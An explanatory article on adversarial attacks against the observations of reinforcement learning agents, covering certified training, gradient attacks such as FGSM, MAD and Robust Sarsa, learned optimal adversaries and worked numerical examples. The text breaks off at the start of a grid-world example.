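# Testing certified reinforcement learning policies against learned adversaries

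## Agents that act on perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent chooses its actions from observations, such as the pixels of a video game, a robot's joint angles or a car's GPS position. Real observations contain errors, and an attacker with access to the sensors can add more. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces the first such attacks on neural-network agents to 2017. The added noise was often too faint for a person to notice.

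Researchers responded with training methods that keep an agent's actions nearly constant under small observation errors, and some of these methods come with proofs about part of the agent's behavior. Testers still assess the agent's robustness largely by experiment, searching for perturbations that ruin its performance. A failed search can mean either that the agent is robust or that the search was poor. Several well-known defenses seemed robust because the searches were poor.

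### A walking robot and its return

Walker2d is a standard test task in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a flat two-legged figure has to walk forward without falling. At each time step, the simulator's state, written s, describes the positions and velocities of the body parts. The agent receives an observation of that state, a list of 17 numbers according to Gym's *Walker2D* page, and outputs an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the leg joints. When the observation is not perturbed, the papers treat state and observation as the same thing and write s for both. The policy, π, is a rule, here a small neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

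At each step, the walker earns a reward for forward speed and a fixed bonus for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. According to the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the task, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso tilts too far. The return is the total reward from one episode, and a well-trained walker reaches roughly 4,500.

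Theory and training use a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward by the number of steps that precede it, so that the expected discounted return of a policy is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ].

With γ = 0.99, a common choice for these tasks, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Two torques may earn the walker the same reward at this step but have different action values because one of them begins a stumble that ends in a fall 20 steps later.

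Two kinds of agent recur in the experiments. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, where the observation is a screen image and the actions are a few joystick moves, a neural network supplies the estimates and the agent is called a deep Q-network (DQN).

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy directly. It runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and discourages large changes in any single update. On MuJoCo tasks, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution over continuous torques.

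### The observation adversary

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized the attack setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which is the usual formulation. In an SA-MDP, the observation adversary is a function ν that replaces the true state s with another observation ν(s) before the policy receives it. The policy chooses its action from ν(s), while the simulator computes the reward and the next state from s and that action.

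Suppose the walker's torso leans forward and the adversary reports a slightly smaller lean. The policy outputs torques that would suit the more upright body. The body's actual lean is unchanged, and the physics continues from there. At the next step, the adversary starts from the new true state and may again report a slightly inaccurate observation. The error in the observation therefore never exceeds its limit, but its effects on the body can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

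In this setting, perturbations change the agent's observations but not the true state. Noise in a car's GPS reading does not move the car, and altered pixels in an Atari game do not move the ball. Work on robust Markov decision processes instead changes the world, for instance the robot's mass or friction, and leaves the observations alone. Both are called "robust reinforcement learning", but a defense against one need not help against the other. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the reason: a policy that reacts smoothly to its input gains no protection from that smoothness when the world changes after the agent has made its decision.

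The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its policy stays fixed. The adversary knows the true state and, in most of the attacks, has access to the victim's network. It cannot alter the environment. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) state these assumptions in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, and most of the literature shares them.

An adversary with no limits could blank out the screen, which would make the problem trivial. Each state s therefore has a set B(s) of allowed observations, and ν(s) must lie in it. In nearly all the experiments, B(s) is a box containing every observation whose coordinates each differ from those of s by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The two papers by Zhang and colleagues use the values below, and Sun and colleagues reused the MuJoCo budgets in their own tests.

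| Task | What the agent observes | Budget ε per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | screen pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 1/255 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 numbers | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 0.15 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 numbers | 0.15 |

On Atari, the budget lets every pixel change at once by up to one brightness level out of 255. The MuJoCo budgets apply to normalized observations, where each coordinate has been rescaled by its usual spread. A budget of 0.05 is therefore about a twentieth of a standard deviation, whether the coordinate is an angle or a speed.

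Perturbed observations can do damage even when the policy is not a neural network, as a toy example in the 2020 paper shows. The example has three states and two actions. The second action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, the first action earns 1 in the other two states, and the remaining choices earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, the best policy collects a discounted return of 100. Suppose an adversary can report any state to the agent. If it reports the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others, the same policy picks the wrong action every time and collects 0. A policy that picks each action with equal probability collects 50 on average with or without the adversary, because its behavior does not depend on the observation. The policy with the best clean return, meaning the return on unperturbed observations, can therefore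 be the worst under attack.

### Training with proved bounds

For a given state, certified training computes limits on everything the network could output for any observation in B(s), and adds a penalty when those limits are wide. Because the box B(s) contains too many observations to try individually, the computation passes the whole box through the network layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the simplest method, interval bound propagation, in which a layer that computes Wz + b turns a box with center μ and half-width r into one with center Wμ + b and half-width |W|r. For example, if a layer computes 2x − 3y and both inputs may move by up to 0.05, the output may move by up to 0.25. The final interval contains every output the adversary could cause, and usually some it could not, because each layer replaces the true set of outputs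 with a box that encloses it. Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with tighter methods of the same family, known as convex relaxations, and raised the budget gradually from zero during training.

Applying this to the two kinds of agent gives SA-DQN and SA-PPO. SA-DQN penalizes the largest amount by which another action's estimated value could exceed that of the action the agent prefers at s, for any observation in B(s). If the bound proves that no other action's value can exceed it anywhere in B(s), no perturbation within B(s) can change the agent's action at that step. The action certification rate is the share of such steps in a run. SA-PPO penalizes the largest distance the center of the action distribution could move as the observation varies within B(s), relative to the distribution's spread.

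Both methods also have a variant that replaces the proved bound with a gradient search for a bad observation. The search can miss the worst observation, so a small penalty in this variant gives no guarantee. The SA-PPO agents attacked in the 2021 paper were trained with the version that uses convex relaxations.

Even that version has no proven return. Torques are continuous, so a perturbation will nearly always change them somewhat, and the bound limits only how much they change at a single state. Proving a return would require bounding how the changed torques move the body, how the policy acts in the resulting posture, and so on for up to 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues say that for most tasks they cannot obtain a "certified reward".

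Their paper does contain a theorem that links changes in the policy to lost return, and it motivates the penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected its constant and restated it. In their form, the loss in discounted return is at most

2·R / (1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance),

where R is the largest possible size of a single reward. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and the attacked policy assign to any set of actions, and the average runs over the states that the clean policy visits.

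For γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying the average distance is 20,000·R (the original constant would have given 19,802·R). Two discounted returns can differ by at most 200·R, so the theorem is informative only if the average distance stays below one percent. The theorem gives a sound reason to train for small changes in the policy, but its bound will usually be too loose to guarantee anything about a particular walker.

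### Certified, worst-case and attack return

Three quantities compete for the title of "return under attack", and much confusion in this field comes from reading one as another. The worst-case return is the victim's expected return under the strongest adversary within the budget. It is the number one would like to know. A certified return is a proved lower bound on it: Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define it as a value below which no permitted sequence of perturbations can push the victim. An attack return is what the victim collects under one particular attack that somebody ran. They always stand in the same order:

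certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ attack return.

The left-hand inequality holds by definition if the proof is correct. The right-hand inequality holds because the worst case is the minimum return over all permitted adversaries, and the attack is one of them. An adversary may also leave the observation unchanged, so the clean return is another upper bound on the worst case, though often too loose to be useful.

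All three terms must refer to the same policy, starting conditions and budget, which is easy to overlook when comparing papers. Many certified returns are for a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to its input before acting, and do not apply to the original agent. Some certificates also measure the budget differently. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the perturbation over a whole episode, whereas the tests on SA-PPO allow up to ε at every step. Attack returns are also averages over a finite number of episodes, 50 in most of the MuJoCo tests, so a measured value can fall slightly below the true worst case by chance.

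The right-hand inequality matters most in practice. Sampling error aside, the return under an attack can only overstate the victim's robustness. Results for the SA-PPO walker show how large the overstatement can be. Its clean return is 4,487. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, its return was 4,867 under random noise within the budget of 0.05. An attack that pushes each action as far as possible from its clean value, one step at a time, reduced the return to 3,668, an 18 percent loss that might be reported as a successful defense. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning to minimize the return over whole episodes reduced it to 2,908. A second learned adversary, which uses a gradient method to find each perturbation, reduced it to 1,042, a loss of 77 percent.

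The walker's network, budget and worst-case return were the same in all of these tests, and only the attack improved. The last figure shows that the worst-case return is about 1,042 or lower. SA-PPO has no certified return, so there is no proven limit on how much lower it might be.

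## Gradient attacks that look one step ahead

The earliest attacks on neural-network agents came from image classification, where an attacker tries to get one wrong label for one picture. Against an agent, the attacker repeats the procedure independently at every time step. The attacker takes the true state s, searches the box B(s) for an observation ŝ that does well on some objective, and passes ŝ to the victim. These one-step attacks take little compute, and testers still rely on them. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing agents, provides three attacks, all of which use only the current observation.

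Most one-step attacks search with gradients. The gradient of the objective gives, for each coordinate of the observation, how fast the objective rises as that coordinate increases. An attacker with access to the victim's network computes it by backpropagation, the same calculation used in training to adjust the network's weights. The attacks below differ mainly in their objectives, and those differences matter a great deal.

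### Pushing the victim off its preferred action

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step. Every coordinate moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s)),

where L is a loss that the attacker wants to raise. For a linear function this step is exactly optimal. In the earlier example of a layer that computes 2x − 3y, it raises x and lowers y by the full budget, which produces the largest possible increase. A neural network is only roughly linear around s, so there the step can miss the best perturbation.

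The loss requires a correct action to compare against, but game frames, unlike training images, don't come with correct labels. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the victim plays well and treated its preferred action a*, the one with the highest probability at s, as correct. The loss is −log π(a* | ŝ), which rises as the preferred action becomes less likely.

A DQN chooses its action without using probabilities, and a tiny change to the screen usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, Huang and colleagues therefore turned the value estimates into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher estimates higher probabilities. The DQN under attack still chose its actions as before.

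The tests covered agents from three training algorithms on four Atari games. A perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the attacked frames would be indistinguishable from the originals if converted to ordinary 8-bit images. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network also lowered returns, though by less, so an attacker could do some damage without access to the victim's network.

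Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so the search can follow the curvature of the network. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used on DQN agents in 2020, each of K steps moves every coordinate by ε/K, so the total change to a coordinate cannot exceed the budget ε. They usually used 10 steps, and 50 against their most robust agents, but the extra steps did not lower those agents' returns any further. More steps improve the search for a given objective but cannot help if that objective predicts the return poorly.

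### Using a critic to find bad actions

FGSM may change a victim's preferred action without doing much harm, because it may only swap one joystick move for another that is almost as good. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* and instead targeted the action with the lowest value at the true state. Their attack computes one gradient to make that action more likely, tries random step lengths along it, and keeps the observation whose resulting action has the lowest value.

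On two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this attack did more damage than FGSM. A cruder attack, which drew random noise several times and kept the draw that led to the lowest-valued action, also did more damage than FGSM. It used no gradient, but it had a better objective.

Continuous actions such as torques do not come in a short list from which to pick the worst. Here Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that trains two networks together. One is the policy, which outputs a single action. The other is a critic, a network that estimates the action value Q(s, a). The attacker looks for an observation that makes the policy output an action with a low value, using the gradient

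∂Q/∂s + ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂s.

The first term should not be in the formula, because it measures how the value would change if the body itself were in a different posture, and an observation adversary cannot move the body. Suppose that actually leaning further would lower the walker's value by 5 per unit, but reporting a larger lean would make the policy choose torques that raise the value by 2 per unit. The formula adds these to get −3, so the attacker reports a larger lean and improves the victim's torques. Random step lengths do not fix this, because all the candidates lie in the same wrong direction.

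In 2020, Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack by holding the critic's state input at the true s and minimizing Q(s, π(ŝ)) over ŝ. The gradient is then just ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂ŝ, which equals +2 in the example, so the attacker reports a smaller lean. They found the corrected attack more successful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same correction.

The corrected gradient still depends on the critic's accuracy, because it multiplies the policy's sensitivity to the observation by the critic's slope with respect to the action. If that slope has the wrong sign, the attack steers the victim toward better actions, and if it is close to zero, the attack direction is mostly noise. The agent uses its critic only during training and acts without it afterwards, so a high return under this attack may reflect a defect in the critic rather than a robust policy.

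PPO agents lack a suitable critic, because PPO learns a state value V(s), the expected discounted return from state s, but no action values. For their PPO tests, Zhang and colleagues adapted the critic attack to search for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). This finds a posture from which the walker would do badly if the posture were real. But the action the policy takes in response may still suit the true posture. For example, a walker whose observations show it stumbling may step more carefully.

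### Moving the action as far as possible

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does without a critic. Zhang and colleagues derived it from their theorem that bounds the lost return by the change in the action distribution: if large changes permit large losses, an attacker can try to cause the largest change at every step. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a PPO policy with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state, maximizing the divergence amounts to maximizing

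(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

If the torques vary independently, this is the sum of their squared shifts, each divided by that torque's variance. A shift of 0.1 counts as 1 for a torque with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.04 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker needs only the victim's policy network. The formula does not include rewards, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses MAD as a baseline, calls it "reward- and cost-agnostic".

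Plain gradient ascent cannot start this attack from the natural starting point, the unperturbed observation ŝ = s. The distance there is zero and cannot be negative, so s is a minimum and the gradient is zero. For example, for a policy with one input, one output, mean μ(s) = 3s and a standard deviation of 1, the objective is 9(ŝ − s)² and its slope is 18(ŝ − s), which is 0 at ŝ = s. An attacker who starts there and follows the gradient never moves, however sensitive the policy is, and would record the clean return as the return under attack. FGSM avoids this problem because the probability of the preferred action usually does not peak at s.

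Zhang and colleagues solved it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient at every step. The attacker takes the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient, moves by a fixed step size and clips the result to B(s). At the first step the gradient is zero, so the noise alone determines the direction. If the noise moves ŝ to s + 0.01 in the example, the slope becomes 0.18 and points away from s, so the next steps tend to move ŝ toward the edge of the box. The noise can also move the search out of shallow local peaks, but it does not guarantee finding the largest possible action change.

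*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves the same problem more simply by starting from observations with a small random perturbation. It then maximizes the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, this distance is one eighth of the MAD expression, so maximizing either one gives the same observation.

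Their experiments on simulated cars also show how much the attack's objective matters. They compared their attack, which targets the whole action distribution, with a version of PGD that pushes one randomly sampled action away from another. On a task where the car has to drive in a circle, the clean return was 42.1. PGD reduced it to 41.4 with 50 steps and 40.9 with 100, no better than single-step FGSM, which also reached 40.9. Their attack reduced it to 33.4 with 50 steps, and another 50 steps did not lower it further.

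However, a large change in the victim's actions does not always reduce its return much. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked a walker controlled from camera images by DreamerV3, an agent that keeps an internal memory of what it has seen. MAD clearly shifted the distribution of the agent's actions, yet the return fell by less than 2 percent, from 952 to 935. The paper's own attack, which lowers the critic's value estimate, cut the return by 26 percent with the same pixel budget. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MAD, since the algorithm in the paper's appendix starts MAD at zero perturbation, where its gradient is zero.

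### Robust Sarsa

The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack, also from the 2020 paper, combines the corrected critic attack with a critic trained specifically for attacking. The attacker first runs the fixed victim and records, at each step, the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. These five items give the Sarsa algorithm its name. The attacker then trains a network Q to minimize

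Σ [r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where the maximum runs over actions â close to a.

The first sum is the temporal-difference loss. The value of an action should equal the reward it earns plus the discounted value of the victim's next action, and the loss penalizes deviations from this. If the reward is 4, γ is 0.99 and the next action has a value of 300, the current action should have a value of 4 + 297 = 301. An estimate of 311 is off by 10 and adds 10² = 100 to the loss. Because the victim's policy is fixed, any tester who can run the agent can learn these values, even for PPO agents that never had an action-value critic.

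The second sum is the robustness penalty. The temporal-difference loss constrains the critic only at actions the victim took. Between those actions, the critic may have steep slopes that correspond to nothing in the environment, and an attack that follows the critic's gradient would follow them. The penalty flattens these slopes by limiting how much the estimate can change when the action changes slightly. To handle the maximum, Zhang and colleagues applied the same convex relaxations they had used to train their robust agents.

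A λ that is too large would also flatten real differences between actions, so Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and kept the critic that produced the lowest return. Sun and colleagues later reported the best result from 30 such critics.

The penalty usually made the attack much stronger. Against SA-PPO on Hopper, a critic trained without it reduced the return to 3,015, and one trained with it reduced the return to 1,236. An ordinary DDPG agent balancing a pendulum kept its full score of 1,000 against a critic trained without the penalty but fell to 92 against one trained with it. One exception was ordinary PPO on Humanoid, a task with a full two-legged body and 376 observed numbers. Its return fell to 716 against the critic without the penalty and to 1,036 against the one with it, so a careful tester would run both.

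### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on ordinary PPO and on the version of SA-PPO trained with convex relaxations. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. Hopper and Walker2d had their usual budgets, and Humanoid's was 0.075.

| Task | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Critic (V) | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
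| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,401 | 6,208 | 6,398 | 6,380 | 4,707 |

On Hopper, SA-PPO kept 93 percent of its return under MAD but only a third under Robust Sarsa, so testing with MAD alone would have made the defense look almost complete. MAD is also poorly suited to testing SA-PPO in particular, because the penalty in SA-PPO's training limits the same expression that MAD maximizes. A high return under MAD is evidence that the training worked as intended, but weaker evidence that the remaining changes in the action are harmless.

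Under MAD, the ordinary PPO walker lost only 3 percent of its return and scored slightly higher than the SA-PPO walker, even though it had not been trained to be robust. Under Robust Sarsa, it lost 80 percent. On this task, testing with MAD could not distinguish a defended agent from an undefended one.

SA-PPO kept more of its return than ordinary PPO under Robust Sarsa on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on Humanoid. A combined attack using both the MAD and Robust Sarsa objectives lowered SA-PPO's returns only a little further, to 1,224, 2,076 and 4,690. In 2020 these were the strongest published results against SA-PPO. The results depended partly on how the tester set up each attack. MAD left the SA-PPO walker with a return of 4,343 here but 3,668 in the later comparison by Sun and colleagues, who used the victim policies that Zhang and colleagues had released.

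### Why a perfect one-step attack can still fail

Robust Sarsa accounts for only one step of attack. Its action value includes all future rewards, but they are the rewards the victim would earn if the attack stopped after the current step. In practice the attack continues, which can reverse the ranking of the victim's current actions.

Sun and colleagues use a small environment to prove that attacks on the preferred action can fail to find the strongest adversary (their Lemma 25). Their proof uses general rewards, and the numbers here satisfy its conditions. In the starting state s₁, action a₁ leads to state s₂, while a₂ ends the episode with a reward of 0. In s₂, a₁ gives a reward of 10 and a₂ gives −20, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

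The victim picks a₁ with probability 0.8 in both states. Its expected return is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from s₂ and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from s₁. The adversary can raise or lower the probability of a₁ by up to 0.2 in s₁ and 0.3 in s₂ by perturbing the observation.

In both states a₁ is the victim's preferred action and has the higher action value. An attack on the preferred action therefore lowers its probability as far as possible, to 0.6 in s₁ and 0.5 in s₂. This is correct in s₂, where the expected return drops to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. It is a mistake in s₁, because the attack has made s₂ a bad state for the victim, and lowering the probability of a₁ makes the victim less likely to enter it.

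| Adversary | Probability of a₁ in s₁ | Probability of a₁ in s₂ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Suppresses the best action everywhere | 0.6 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Perturbs only in s₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Lures the victim into s₂, then attacks | 1.0 | 0.5 | −5 |

In s₁, the strongest adversary makes the victim's apparently best action more likely. Making that action less likely is worse for the attacker than leaving s₁ alone. A tester who ran the one-step attack would report a return of −3, when the worst case is −5. A better gradient search would not help, because the one-step objective gives −3 even when solved exactly.

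A perfect critic does not help the attack either. In s₁ the true action values of the unattacked victim are 4 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so an attack that minimizes the expected action value also pushes the victim toward a₂ and gets −3. Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this that covers both the critic attack and Robust Sarsa.

MAD can do even worse. With total variation as the distance, shifts to 0.6 and to 1.0 in s₁ are equally large, so the objective does not favor the one that leads to −5. With the KL divergence that Zhang and colleagues use, the distance in both states grows without limit as the probability of a₁ approaches 1, so MAD would push the victim toward a₁ everywhere and raise its expected return from 3.2 to nearly 10.

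Pattanaik and colleagues proposed pushing the victim toward its worst action. This approach has two difficulties, which Sun and colleagues separate in their Lemma 26. One is that if the attacker chooses the worst action using the victim's current action values, the choice again assumes that the victim won't be attacked later. With only two actions, making the worst one more likely is the same as making the best one less likely, so in the example above this attack also ends at −3.

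The attacker could instead rank actions by their values under the worst possible policy, the one that collects the lowest return in every state. That ranking accounts for later bad behavior, but the attack can still miss the most damaging perturbation. For example, in a single decision among three actions with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, a victim that picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected return of 6.5. The attacker can move a probability of 0.2 onto the worst action. Taking it from the action with reward 5 lowers the expected return to 5.5, while taking it from the action with reward 10 lowers it to 4.5. Both perturbations score the same under the attacker's objective, because it counts only the probability of the worst action.

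The worst policy is also hard to find, because the attacker must work out which sequences of actions do the most harm in the environment. That policy may also include actions that no perturbation within the budget can induce. To find the worst case, an attacker has to plan over whole episodes and stay within the budget at every step, which is what reinforcement learning trains an adversary to do.

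## The optimal adversary as a reinforcement learning problem

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the strongest adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. When the victim's policy is fixed, the victim becomes part of the environment in which the adversary acts, like the physics of the walker's joints. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the observation it shows to the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

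### Merging the victim with its environment

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The adversary's problem has this form. Suppose the true state is s and the adversary shows ŝ. The victim draws an action a from π(· | ŝ), and the environment then moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The adversary does not control the victim's draw, so from its side the probability of reaching s′ is an average over the actions the victim might take:

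p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).

The shown observation ŝ enters only through the victim's policy, and the true state s only through the environment.

The reward in this formulation may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, so it is written R(s, a, s′). The adversary's expected reward for a given s′ then averages over the actions that could have led there, each weighted by how likely it was to do so:

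R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)].

Suppose that, after a certain observation, a walker takes a long step with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2. The long step earns 5 and leaves the body upright half the time, while the short step earns 2 and always leaves it upright. The body is then upright with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Given that the body stays upright, the adversary's expected reward is −(0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.6 = −4. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, no division is needed, and the adversary's expected reward for showing ŝ in state s is −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · R(s, a).

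The MDP must also encode the perturbation budget, because an agent in an ordinary MDP may take any action, whereas ŝ must lie in B(s). Zhang and colleagues assign a constant reward C to every observation outside B(s) and set C low enough that the adversary never gains by showing one. With victim rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an adversary that stays within the budget has a return of at least −100, so any C below −100 is low enough.

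Their Lemma 1 shows that an optimal policy in this new MDP is an optimal adversary against the victim. The adversary's value in each state is the negative of the victim's value under attack, so maximizing the adversary's value minimizes the victim's.

### The worst case as a Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This relation is called the Bellman equation. For a victim under attack, the adversary picks the observation that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper expresses this with an operator ℒ that turns one table of state values V into another:

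(ℒV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

The victim's worst-case values are the one table that ℒ leaves unchanged.

The value V(s′) on the right is the value of s′ to a victim whose observations the adversary will keep perturbing. One-step attacks do not use this value. In the two-state example from the previous section, an attack with a perfect critic assigns s₂ a value of 4, which is its value to an unattacked victim, so it steers the victim away from s₂. The Bellman equation uses −5, the value of s₂ under attack, so solving it gives an adversary that steers the victim into s₂.

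Applying ℒ repeatedly converges to the worst-case values from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in every state, then for a fixed observation ŝ, the two right-hand sides differ only in the term γ·V(s′), so they differ by at most 10γ. Taking the minimum over observations cannot increase this difference. Each application therefore shrinks the largest difference by at least a factor of γ, so all starting guesses converge to the same values.

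This gives an algorithm for small problems. It starts with a value of zero for every state, then goes through the states one by one, tries every observation in B(s) and keeps the lowest result. It repeats these sweeps until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold. The remaining error can be up to γ/(1 − γ) times the threshold, which is 99 times for γ = 0.99. With a small enough threshold, the output comes as close as desired to the worst-case return, whereas another attack would only give an upper bound on it.

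The equation also explains why an optimal adversary exists for a fixed victim. Given the worst-case values, the adversary only has to show the victim, in each state, an observation that attains the minimum, and with finitely many states there is always one. This adversary needs neither memory nor randomness, and it is the strongest possible from every starting state. For continuous states, its existence requires the same mild technical conditions under which any MDP has an optimal policy.

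The argument assumes that the victim has no memory. A victim that remembers earlier observations can respond differently to the same observation at different times, so the state of the merged process would have to include the victim's memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a recurrent network when they attacked victims that used recurrent networks in 2021.

### A three-state example

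The three-state example mentioned in the first section is small enough to solve by hand. Action 1 keeps the victim in its current state. Action 2 moves it from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, or from S₃ to S₁. The victim earns 1 for action 2 in S₁ and for action 1 in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may report any state to the victim, and γ is 0.99. The appendix of the 2020 paper lists rewards with next states that contradict its transitions, so the version here assigns each reward to a state and an action. This version reproduces the values that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

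Without an adversary, the best policy takes action 2 in S₁ and action 1 in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state.

The optimal adversary reports S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. A victim that starts in S₂ sees S₁, takes action 2 and moves to S₃ for no reward. It sees S₁ again, takes action 2 again and moves to S₁, also for no reward. There it sees S₂, takes action 1 and stays in S₁ for no reward. This repeats at every later step, so its return is 0.

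Iterating the operator ℒ gives the same answer. Starting from the clean value of 100 in every state, a misleading report gives 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 and an honest one gives 1 + 99 = 100, so the minimum is 99 in all three states. The next sweep gives 98.01. The value is below 1 after 459 sweeps and converges to 0.

A coin-flipping victim ignores the reports, so every choice in the minimum gives the same result. The victim's value solves V = 0.5 + 0.99·V, which gives V = 50.

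| Policy | Worst-case return from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The two constant policies also ignore the reports, so the adversary cannot influence them. Any other deterministic policy takes different actions after different reports, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and keep the return at 0.

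The example also shows that the victim's problem is harder than the adversary's. To guarantee 100 from S₂, a victim has to take action 1 after every report, because the adversary could send any report from that state. But such a victim earns 0 from S₁, where choosing actions by coin flip earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, although any given policy has an adversary that is best against it from every starting state.

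Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* to prove that giving the victim memory does not remove the conflict. To earn anything from S₁ under honest reports, the victim must at some point take action 2 after an unbroken run of S₁ reports. If the episode starts in S₃ instead, an adversary can send the same run of reports, and action 2 then forfeits a reward.

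The two sides also differ in how much computation they need. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who knows a finite environment and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in time that grows polynomially with their size. Finding even an approximately optimal defense against an adversary who can change observations is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. McMahan and colleagues credit the result for observation attacks to Russo and Proutiere as well as to the 2020 paper, and extend it to attackers who also alter states, actions or rewards. They split each time step into four stages, one for each thing the attacker can change, and discount each stage by the fourth root of γ so that a full step is still discounted by γ.

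### A trap for a policy without a neural network

Early attacks exploited neural networks' erratic responses to faint noise. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a smoother network would solve the problem by attacking a policy that has no network. The agent under attack moves through a small grid toward a target worth +1, past traps worth −1 each. Its policy is a lookup table with one action per cell, computed by an exact planning method, so it contains no approximation error. The adversary may report one of the four neighboring cells instead of the agent's true cell.

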